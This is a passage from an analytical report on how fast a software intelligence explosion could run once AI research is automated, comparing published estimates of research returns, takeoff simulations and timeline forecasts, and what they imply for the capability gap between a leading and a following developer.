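The climbing times run from full automation to that level. The comparison takes both sides at the same level, not on the same day. At 1.56 years in the example with an *r* of 1.5, the leader progresses at 10 OOMs a year and the follower at 2.6. The follower is about four times slower then, but the lead in time is not growing, because the leader was just as slow at the follower's level.

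The lead grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same point. In the growth equation, this happens if the follower has a lower δ (for example, because its research methods are worse) or fewer chips. Suppose the follower needs 25% more time for every step. With an *r* of 1.5, the leader gains its first 4 OOMs in 1.56 years and the follower takes 1.95. By that level, a six-month lead has grown to almost 11 months.

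A stronger explosion turns each month of lead into a larger capability gap, but it leaves less time for such delays to accumulate. With an *r* of 1, the leader needs four years to gain 4 OOMs, so the same 25% handicap adds a year to the lead. With an *r* of 0.7, the leader needs 8.6 years, and the handicap adds more than two years. With an *r* of 1.5, the whole path up to the mathematical endpoint lasts only 1.74 years, so the handicap can add at most about five months.

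The lead shrinks if the follower moves through the same capability levels faster than the leader did. This can happen without any copying if chips become more plentiful, because more chips are available when the follower reaches each level than when the leader did. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with the square root of compute. A follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader needs only 71% of the leader's current research capacity to keep pace, because that is what the leader had six months earlier. If the leader halted and that follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of six. Assuming a fixed stock of chips removes this effect. That assumption is a reasonable approximation over a few months but a poor one over several years.

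Knowledge that spreads from the leader also speeds up the follower. According to the review of Kokotajlo's argument, if everyone innovates ten times as fast, keeping the same lead in years requires ten times as many secret ideas. In the example with an *r* of 1.5, a six-month lead requires an advantage of 0.5 OOM at the start. After 1.56 years, the same lead requires the leader to have kept 2.35 OOMs of software improvements from the follower.

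A follower that relies on the leader's ideas is also vulnerable to losing access to them. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and learning from the leader makes up the difference. If the leader kept its discoveries secret from the moment of full automation, such a follower would fall far below the leader's earlier pace, and the lead would grow in months as well as in OOMs.

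## Estimating the returns to research effort

Nobody can measure *r* after full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from years in which people did the research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research input grew:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If both grew at steady rates, this ratio equals λ/β in the growth equation. Estimates of *r* differ mostly because they are based on different data for the two growth rates.

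### One estimate in full

Tadepalli estimates an *r* of 1.07 from public data. The growth rates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so software efficiency that triples in a year grows by 1.10 log points.

For software efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four measurements of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Half the weight goes to inference compute, the compute needed to run models, because it determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the inference compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, or 1.17 log points. The other three measure training compute and have a weight of one sixth each. They are 0.99 log points a year for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language-model improvements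 that help equally at every scale.

efficiency growth = 1.17 ÷ 2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) ÷ 6 = 0.92

Tadepalli measures research input by the number of employees at leading AI companies. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year and the staff of AI companies more broadly by about 0.88. Tadepalli uses 0.86 in the estimate.

r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

At these rates, efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months and staff about every 9.7 months. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.08 times for each doubling of research input, just above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

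### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, the researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

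For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the authors who published in the field, so they started from a broad range of possible values and updated it on that single data point. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from it. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result than to these estimates.

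In their Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from these figures and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. They also argue that the estimates for AI leave out improvements made after training and new capabilities, each of which might double *r*. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments.

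Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 for the returns to research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research input by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates of the returns to research effort are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

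| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed chips | The same, adjusted by judgment | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
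| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running and training AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the Forethought ranges are based partly on judgment. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

Software has much higher returns than the economy as a whole, for which Epoch AI reports estimates of 0.25 to 0.32. Computer hardware has even higher returns. Forethought cites figures of about 7 for hardware's long history and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high.

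### Why the estimates differ

The estimated returns depend most on the measure of software efficiency. In the table below, only that measure changes, and research input always grows by 0.86 log points a year, as in Tadepalli's calculation.

| Measure of software progress | Efficiency gain a year | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
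| Training for language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Running language models | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Ho's best guess for all training, including data and later improvements | 10 times | 2.7 |

The lowest figure comes from an experiment that retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of that came from changes that help more at larger scales. If companies got these gains mainly by training larger models, more researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat them. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concludes that faster measured progress raises *r* and dependence on scale lowers it. After weighing the evidence, Ho considers a software explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

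Training efficiency is also only a proxy for the quantity the feedback loop depends on. Cheaper training can let a company train a better model for the same cost, but the value of a better model for research is hard to express as a number of researchers. Cheaper training does not by itself let the company run more automated researchers.

Research input is just as hard to define. If software efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, staff at the leading companies as the input gives an *r* of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give 4.4. Combining a leading company's staff with its research computing power gives 0.8. (Ho and Whitfill's own figures for OpenAI, which use a slightly higher rate of software progress, give 0.96 on this last measure.)

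Counting research effort at only one company or in one field leaves out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which researchers developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise *r*, since academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have. But it would raise *r* too much if much of the academic work did not help at the scale of the best models.

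Even with good data, it may not be clear which measure of research input is right. In many of the cases that Erdil and colleagues examined, no measure explained progress significantly better than assuming that research effort had no effect. This is a serious weakness, because dividing one growth rate by another gives a value of *r* whether or not one caused the other.

All these estimates also use data on human researchers from a time when AI contributed little. AI's contribution is now growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Growth in headcount therefore increasingly understates growth in research input, so dividing the latest software progress by the latest growth in staff would give too high an *r*.

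### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli also estimates the returns to the two kinds of improvement described earlier. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing a task better counts as efficiency. A software intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

More efficient AI cannot replace more capable AI because research tasks depend on one another. Efficiency brings a company closer to a limit on its research capacity, but that limit rises only when AI can do more of the tasks. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and people have to do the rest. Under the central assumption in Tadepalli's model about how well some tasks can make up for others, even unlimited AI labor would raise research capacity only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks,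 the limit would be about 370-fold.

When the number of chips is fixed, making AI more capable cannot replace making it more efficient. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, its research capacity can at most double, even if AI can do nearly every task. Automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labor over more of them. The workforce grows only if AI becomes more efficient, so that the same chips can do more work. Without that growth, progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

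The efficiency condition is the ratio of 1.07 calculated above. Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows every AI research task and whether AI can do it. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's data on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year.

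Turning a time horizon into a share of tasks requires knowing how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to the 96 METR tasks that have human completion times and assumes that AI research follows the same pattern. The curve's slope is 1.31, which means that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

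Two adjustments remain. The first is for software's share of the growth in time horizons, an estimated 46%. The rest of the growth comes from more training compute and would stop if the number of chips were fixed. The second adjustment, 0.39, reflects how strongly tasks depend on one another. A value of 1 would mean that people's work on one task could not make up at all for slow progress on another.

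capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli reports a slope of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Taken at face value, this means AI is taking over new research tasks more than fast enough, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. But the slope comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than much real research and are scored automatically. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the slope to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

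### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs to see how much these uncertainties matter. Capability and efficiency were both sufficient in 49% of them, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli rejects reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. If an analyst dropped the lowest measurement of efficiency growth, 0.09, and divided its weight between the other two training measurements, the central *r* would rise from 1.07 to about 1.24. Efficiency would then be sufficient in roughly two thirds of draws instead of 56%, even though nothing about the world had changed.

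The same caution applies to Forethought's estimate of a 60% chance of acceleration. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1, so the estimate mostly follows from the range they assumed.

Tadepalli's ranking of the uncertainties is more useful than the total. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. AI companies could do more to settle the question by publishing how quickly their models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance than by publishing more benchmark scores.

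Tadepalli's model also omits the compute that experiments need, and it gives little weight to AI that chooses experiments better than any person. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this skill, often called research taste, and found that it improved quickly. The experiment compute saved by better choices doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about every four months at the recent pace. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, using this rate instead of one doubling per 8 points raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which taste alone could sustain an acceleration. Those percentages also depend on assumed ranges, but they suggest that Tadepalli's model omits a strong effect.

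The capability condition helps determine whether and when a country reaches full automation. After that, only the efficiency returns matter, so the relevant estimate for modeling the capability gap is 1.07, which has a wide uncertainty interval.

### How much research can happen at once

An intelligence explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough. Sustaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase that took decades. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after slightly more than a year. Part of that growth comes from adding chips, so the increase would take longer if the number of chips were fixed.

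A workforce that grows this fast may not be able to divide up the work. The growth equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, so it sets no limit on the speedup from adding researchers. If λ is 0.75, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 178 times as fast, and a million times as many make it more than 30,000 times as fast.

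In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine their results.

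Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual prediction from *r* holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises no faster than technology in general, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

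In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out a software explosion, but an *r* above 1 is no longer enough to produce one. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping.

Unlike human researchers, new copies of an AI can start with everything the other copies know, and they can all share code and results immediately. This could raise the limit a great deal, but only once, when AI takes over the research. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a million different researchers would.

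### Feedback from outside software

An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone, but AI could also speed up other research that then improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two such effects. Advances in one field help research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone.

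In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change the result if automation advances fast enough.

These effects take years to reach AI research, so the pace of progress in the first year after automation would depend mainly on software returns. If *r* were somewhat below 1, progress could slow during that year and accelerate again later. By then, the country with more chip factories and a larger economy might have the advantage, regardless of which country automated first.

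### What a wrong r does to the gap

These uncertainties matter little at first but have a very large effect later. The table below repeats the earlier example of a six-month lead, again with β at 0.5, using the central estimates from chess, Tadepalli's data, computer vision and language models, and both ends of Tadepalli's interval.

| *r* | Gap 0.75 years after the leader's full automation | Gap after 1.56 years |
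|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.38 OOM | 0.27 OOM |
| 0.83 | 0.46 OOM | 0.40 OOM |
| 1.07 | 0.52 OOM | 0.56 OOM |
| 1.26 | 0.59 OOM | 0.83 OOM |
| 1.89 | 1.14 OOMs | No finite value |
| 2.52 | No finite value | No finite value |

After nine months, the four central estimates give gaps between threefold and fourteenfold. Ten months later, the first three give gaps between about two-and-a-half-fold and sevenfold. Under the language-model estimate, the equation predicts infinite capability before then, though software would reach its ceiling or some other limit first. An error in *r* therefore distorts the forecast most when the true value is higher than the one assumed. A forecast that uses 1.07 overstates the gap by less than half if the true value is 0.83, but fails to predict the explosion at all if it is 1.89.

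Knowing the correct *r* would not be enough to estimate the gap, which also depends on β. Ho and Whitfill note that λ and β are hard to tell apart in the data. Some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else held back research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That timing is much less certain than the conclusion that progress would speed up.

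A sudden jump in pace at full automation makes *r* even more important. If the first doubling took one month, as in Forethought's example, and *r* were 3 (inside Eth and Davidson's range before they adjust for fixed chips), the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in less than three months. A follower six months behind would not yet have automated its research by then, so the gap would depend mainly on how far software could improve before reaching its ceiling.

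## Estimating how fast and how far an explosion would run

Two explosions with the same *r* can produce very different gaps, depending on how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over, how far software can improve before it reaches its ceiling, and how short a research cycle can get.

These quantities also determine how long the burst lasts. If the burst is shorter than the lead, the leader finishes it before the follower starts, and the gap grows to about the size of the whole burst. If it is longer, the two sides' bursts overlap, and the gap is only what the leader gains in a period as long as the lead.

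### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 simulation for Forethought starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research. They define that as the day AI can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold the stock of chips fixed from then on.

One estimate, from the growth equation, is that this makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that research labor accounts for half of progress and experiments for the other half, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it again, but only by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ is 0.6).

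AI researchers gave similar estimates in surveys. Five who made an overall guess expected the equivalent of about a 10-fold software speed-up. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total was 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

### The distance to the ceiling

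Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling in two steps, using the human brain as a halfway mark. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 arithmetic operations and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, a gain of four orders of magnitude. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

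Then they ask how far learning could improve beyond the brain, and multiply rough guesses for seven possible gains.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
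| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low estimates gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high estimates gives 14, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two steps puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above the software that first automates research. At the pre-automation pace of one OOM a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

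Critics object that these ranges hardly follow from evidence, since the argument doesn't show why a better learning algorithm could be worth a 30-fold gain but not a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. Davidson agreed that this item is especially ungrounded and that a wider range would be reasonable, but said the estimate is still informative. He replied that the distance to human learning can be roughly calculated, and that ten orders of magnitude is far more than any efficiency gain researchers have measured in machine learning, so returns could well fall below 1 along the way.

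### One run, step by step

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. A doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that before automation, software doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, with chips supplying the rest. One year of overall progress at that pace is therefore worth eight doublings of software.

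After automation, each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The new parameter *p* is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of AI research labor doubles. It has a median of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. It has the same role as λ in the earlier growth equation, but is smaller because experiments matter too. After each doubling, *r* falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

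With the median values, the speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling time from three months to about 11 days. The initial *r* is 1.2, and the ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings. Progress accelerates only gently, since each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the last. *r* drops below 1 after about 15 doublings, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The pace peaks at that point, 4.6 months after automation, at almost 11 times the old speed of software progress. It returns to its starting level after 8.7 months and keeps falling.

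On this path the leader makes 1.1 years of progress in the first three months, 2.4 years in the first six and 4.4 years in the first twelve. It does not come close to the ceiling in that time.

Changing the initial speed-up stretches or compresses the whole path, as the next table shows for the low, median and high values.

| Initial speed-up | Time to 1 year of progress | Time to 3 years of progress | Time until the pace is back at its starting level |
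|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 29 months | 35 months |
| 8 | 2.7 months | 7.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 32 | 0.7 months | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |

For a six-month lead, the initial speed-up matters much more than the disputed ceiling. Moving the ceiling from 11 years of progress away to 6 would lower the leader's gain in the first six months from 2.4 years to 2.2, and moving it to 16 would raise the gain to 2.5. Raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 would increase the gain from half a year to almost six years. The ceiling matters more for a twelve-month lead, where the gain ranges from 3.4 to 5.2 years depending on the ceiling, and it matters most if *r* starts high.

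### Many runs at once

Because all four parameters are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden used the Monte Carlo method. They drew a random value for each parameter from its range, ran the simulation, repeated this many times and counted how often each outcome occurred. For three of the parameters they drew values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 was as likely as one between 8 and 32. They drew the distance to the ceiling evenly between 6 and 16 years.

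At least three years of overall progress took place within one year in about 60% of runs, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress took place within one year in about 20% of runs, and within four months in about 10%. Software had supplied only half of past progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

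The authors conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The upper limit follows almost directly from the assumed ceiling, which was at most 16 years of progress away, so no run could contain 30. In 40% of draws the ceiling was less than ten years away, which ruled out ten years of progress whatever the other parameters were. When Davidson extended the range beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, so that result is more dependable.

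The simulated explosion is somewhat larger when AI approaches full automation of research gradually. In a variant where AI increasingly speeds up research over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the higher returns and more distant ceiling they assumed for that variant, which they chose because it starts from today's less advanced software.

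These estimates leave out chip growth, which would speed up the explosion, and treat data as part of software, although AI researchers might not find another source as rich as the internet. A later Forethought article considers whether data bottlenecks, such as a need for millions of recorded examples of every job, could stop an explosion from accelerating, and concludes that this is doubtful.

### The time one cycle takes

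The simulation lets doubling times shrink without lower limit. Ord argues that this leaves out the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop.

Capability could become infinite by some date (a vertical asymptote) only if generation times, the lengths of successive cycles, shrank toward zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the first cycle took 100 days and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 200 days. But if the cycles took 100 days, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would never become infinite, however much each cycle added.

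If a system starts with a capability of 1 and gains the square of its current capability in every cycle, it reaches 2 after the first cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After six cycles its capability is more than ten trillion, but still finite. If the same rule worked continuously, capability would become infinite by the end of the first cycle.

The standard growth equation cannot represent this kind of explosion, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it makes capability infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations can. If progress is proportional to A × log(A), for example, the growth rate keeps rising forever but capability is finite at every date. Such growth is a narrow special case when feedback is continuous, but Ord finds that it is the default form of faster-than-exponential growth when feedback comes in cycles that cannot become arbitrarily short.

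An observer who saw monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could not conclude that an asymptote was coming. Measuring *r* over a few months would not be enough either, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change over the whole path. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

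Ord therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would happen in stages. Growth would speed up while automation shortens the cycle, continue at a fast but constant rate once the cycle is as short as it can get, and then level off near a ceiling. During the middle stage, the gap would be large but would no longer widen.

### Training runs that take months

Training may be the longest unavoidable step in the cycle. If every generation needed a new three-month training run, a three-month lead would amount to at most one generation, and a twelve-month lead to at most four.

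However, a company can shorten its training runs if it accepts slower acceleration. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) starts from an estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To keep up with that faster pace, training also has to take half as long. The company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very fast explosion, where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, so acceleration takes twice as long.

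That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as research speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, the first runs afterward would still be long. A second calculation in the same note covers this case and starts with algorithms doubling in efficiency about every month. The table shows the number of months until software becomes infinite in the equation.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
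|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

From a 100-day start, an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless the feedback is extremely strong. The note's estimates are explicitly rough. They leave out improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompting or more efficient ways to run a model, which could speed up the explosion. They also assume that developers can shorten training by spreading it over more chips. If they cannot, retraining would cause much longer delays.

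Including retraining hardly changes the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. When they added it, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at almost 60%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year at almost 20%. Their median run accelerates gently enough that training times need not fall much after the initial jump, and their estimate of that jump already allows for training time.

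### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts before full automation and lets the supply of chips grow. The same forecasting group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The first of the model's three stages ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. People still choose the experiments at that point, so the second stage covers AI's improvement in research taste. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researchers and makes all human researchers obsolete. This corresponds to full automation of AI research.

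The third stage, the explosion itself, has three further milestones. The first is a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. The second is AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The third is artificial superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental work by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

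Davidson and Houlden measure feedback by software efficiency, and this model measures it mainly by taste. The company runs short of chips for experiments, so coding matters less and less and the explosion depends on getting more from each experiment. With the median values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, growth in compute and further gains in coding can still carry a project to superintelligence.

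In December 2025, Lifland used the model to estimate a 26% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so in less than three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60% by judgment, mainly because AI would also speed up chip design and production. This interval includes the second stage, so the burst after full automation would be shorter than the whole interval.

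The group has since made some changes that slow takeoff in the model and others that speed it up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. New evidence on research taste led Lifland to assume faster improvement. In a quarter of simulations, his co-author Brendan Halstead set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, to allow for delays that the equations may miss.

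Forecasts of when the explosion starts have moved much further. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, after new evidence that AI was already speeding up research, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

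An earlier start does not by itself make the burst shorter, although the two go together in the model. In the original version, the start date was also highly sensitive to how quickly the length of tasks AI can do was assumed to accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the forecasters had added two other methods, based on the speed-up of programmers' work and AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that all three methods gave similar dates.

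The *AI 2027* scenario offers another estimate of the burst's length. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff somewhat.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous AI developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the split is weak evidence of how common each view is. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026)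 reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon.

### Does the leader finish before the follower starts?

The next table compares these bursts with leads of three, six and twelve months. "During" means the follower reaches the starting point while the leader's burst is still under way, and "after" means the follower reaches it once the burst is over.

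The lengths in the table are not strictly comparable. For Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the length is the time until the pace of progress returns to its starting level, although progress remains fast for some time afterward. For the retraining calculation, it is the time until software would become infinite. For the AI Futures Project's forecasts, it is the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

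| Model and case | Length of burst | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, speed-up of 32 | 2.2 months | After | After | After |
| Davidson and Houlden, speed-up of 8 | 8.7 months | During | During | After |
| Davidson and Houlden, speed-up of 2 | 35 months | During | During | During |
| Retraining, 100-day first run, very strong feedback | 4.6 months | During | After | After |
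| Retraining, 100-day first run, weaker feedback | 27 months | During | During | During |
| *AI 2027* scenario | About 12 months | During | During | Near the end |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's forecast of December 2025 | 30% chance of under 12 months | Probably during | Probably during | Probably during |

A three-month lead is shorter than the explosion in every case but the fastest, so the follower would normally start during the leader's explosion. A twelve-month lead is long enough for the leader to finish before the follower starts in about half the cases. The result for a six-month lead depends on the initial speed-up and how quickly companies can retrain. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, a follower six months behind starts about six weeks after the leader's pace has peaked.

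The length of the burst also determines which unknown matters most. If the follower starts during the leader's burst, the gap depends mainly on the leader's speed, and therefore on the initial speed-up and the generation time. If the follower starts afterward, the gap depends mainly on how far software improved before the burst ended, so almost all the uncertainty about the ceiling carries over into the gap. A leader that is twelve months ahead would therefore have more reason to care about the ceiling than one that is three months ahead.

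## Adjusting for limits on experiments and unequal chip stocks

The growth equation includes only one input to research, the labor of people or AI systems. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their US rivals. A shortage of chips for experiments narrows the capability gap by slowing the leader's burst of progress, but the follower's smaller chip stock slows its own research and widens the gap.

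### A million researchers sharing one cluster

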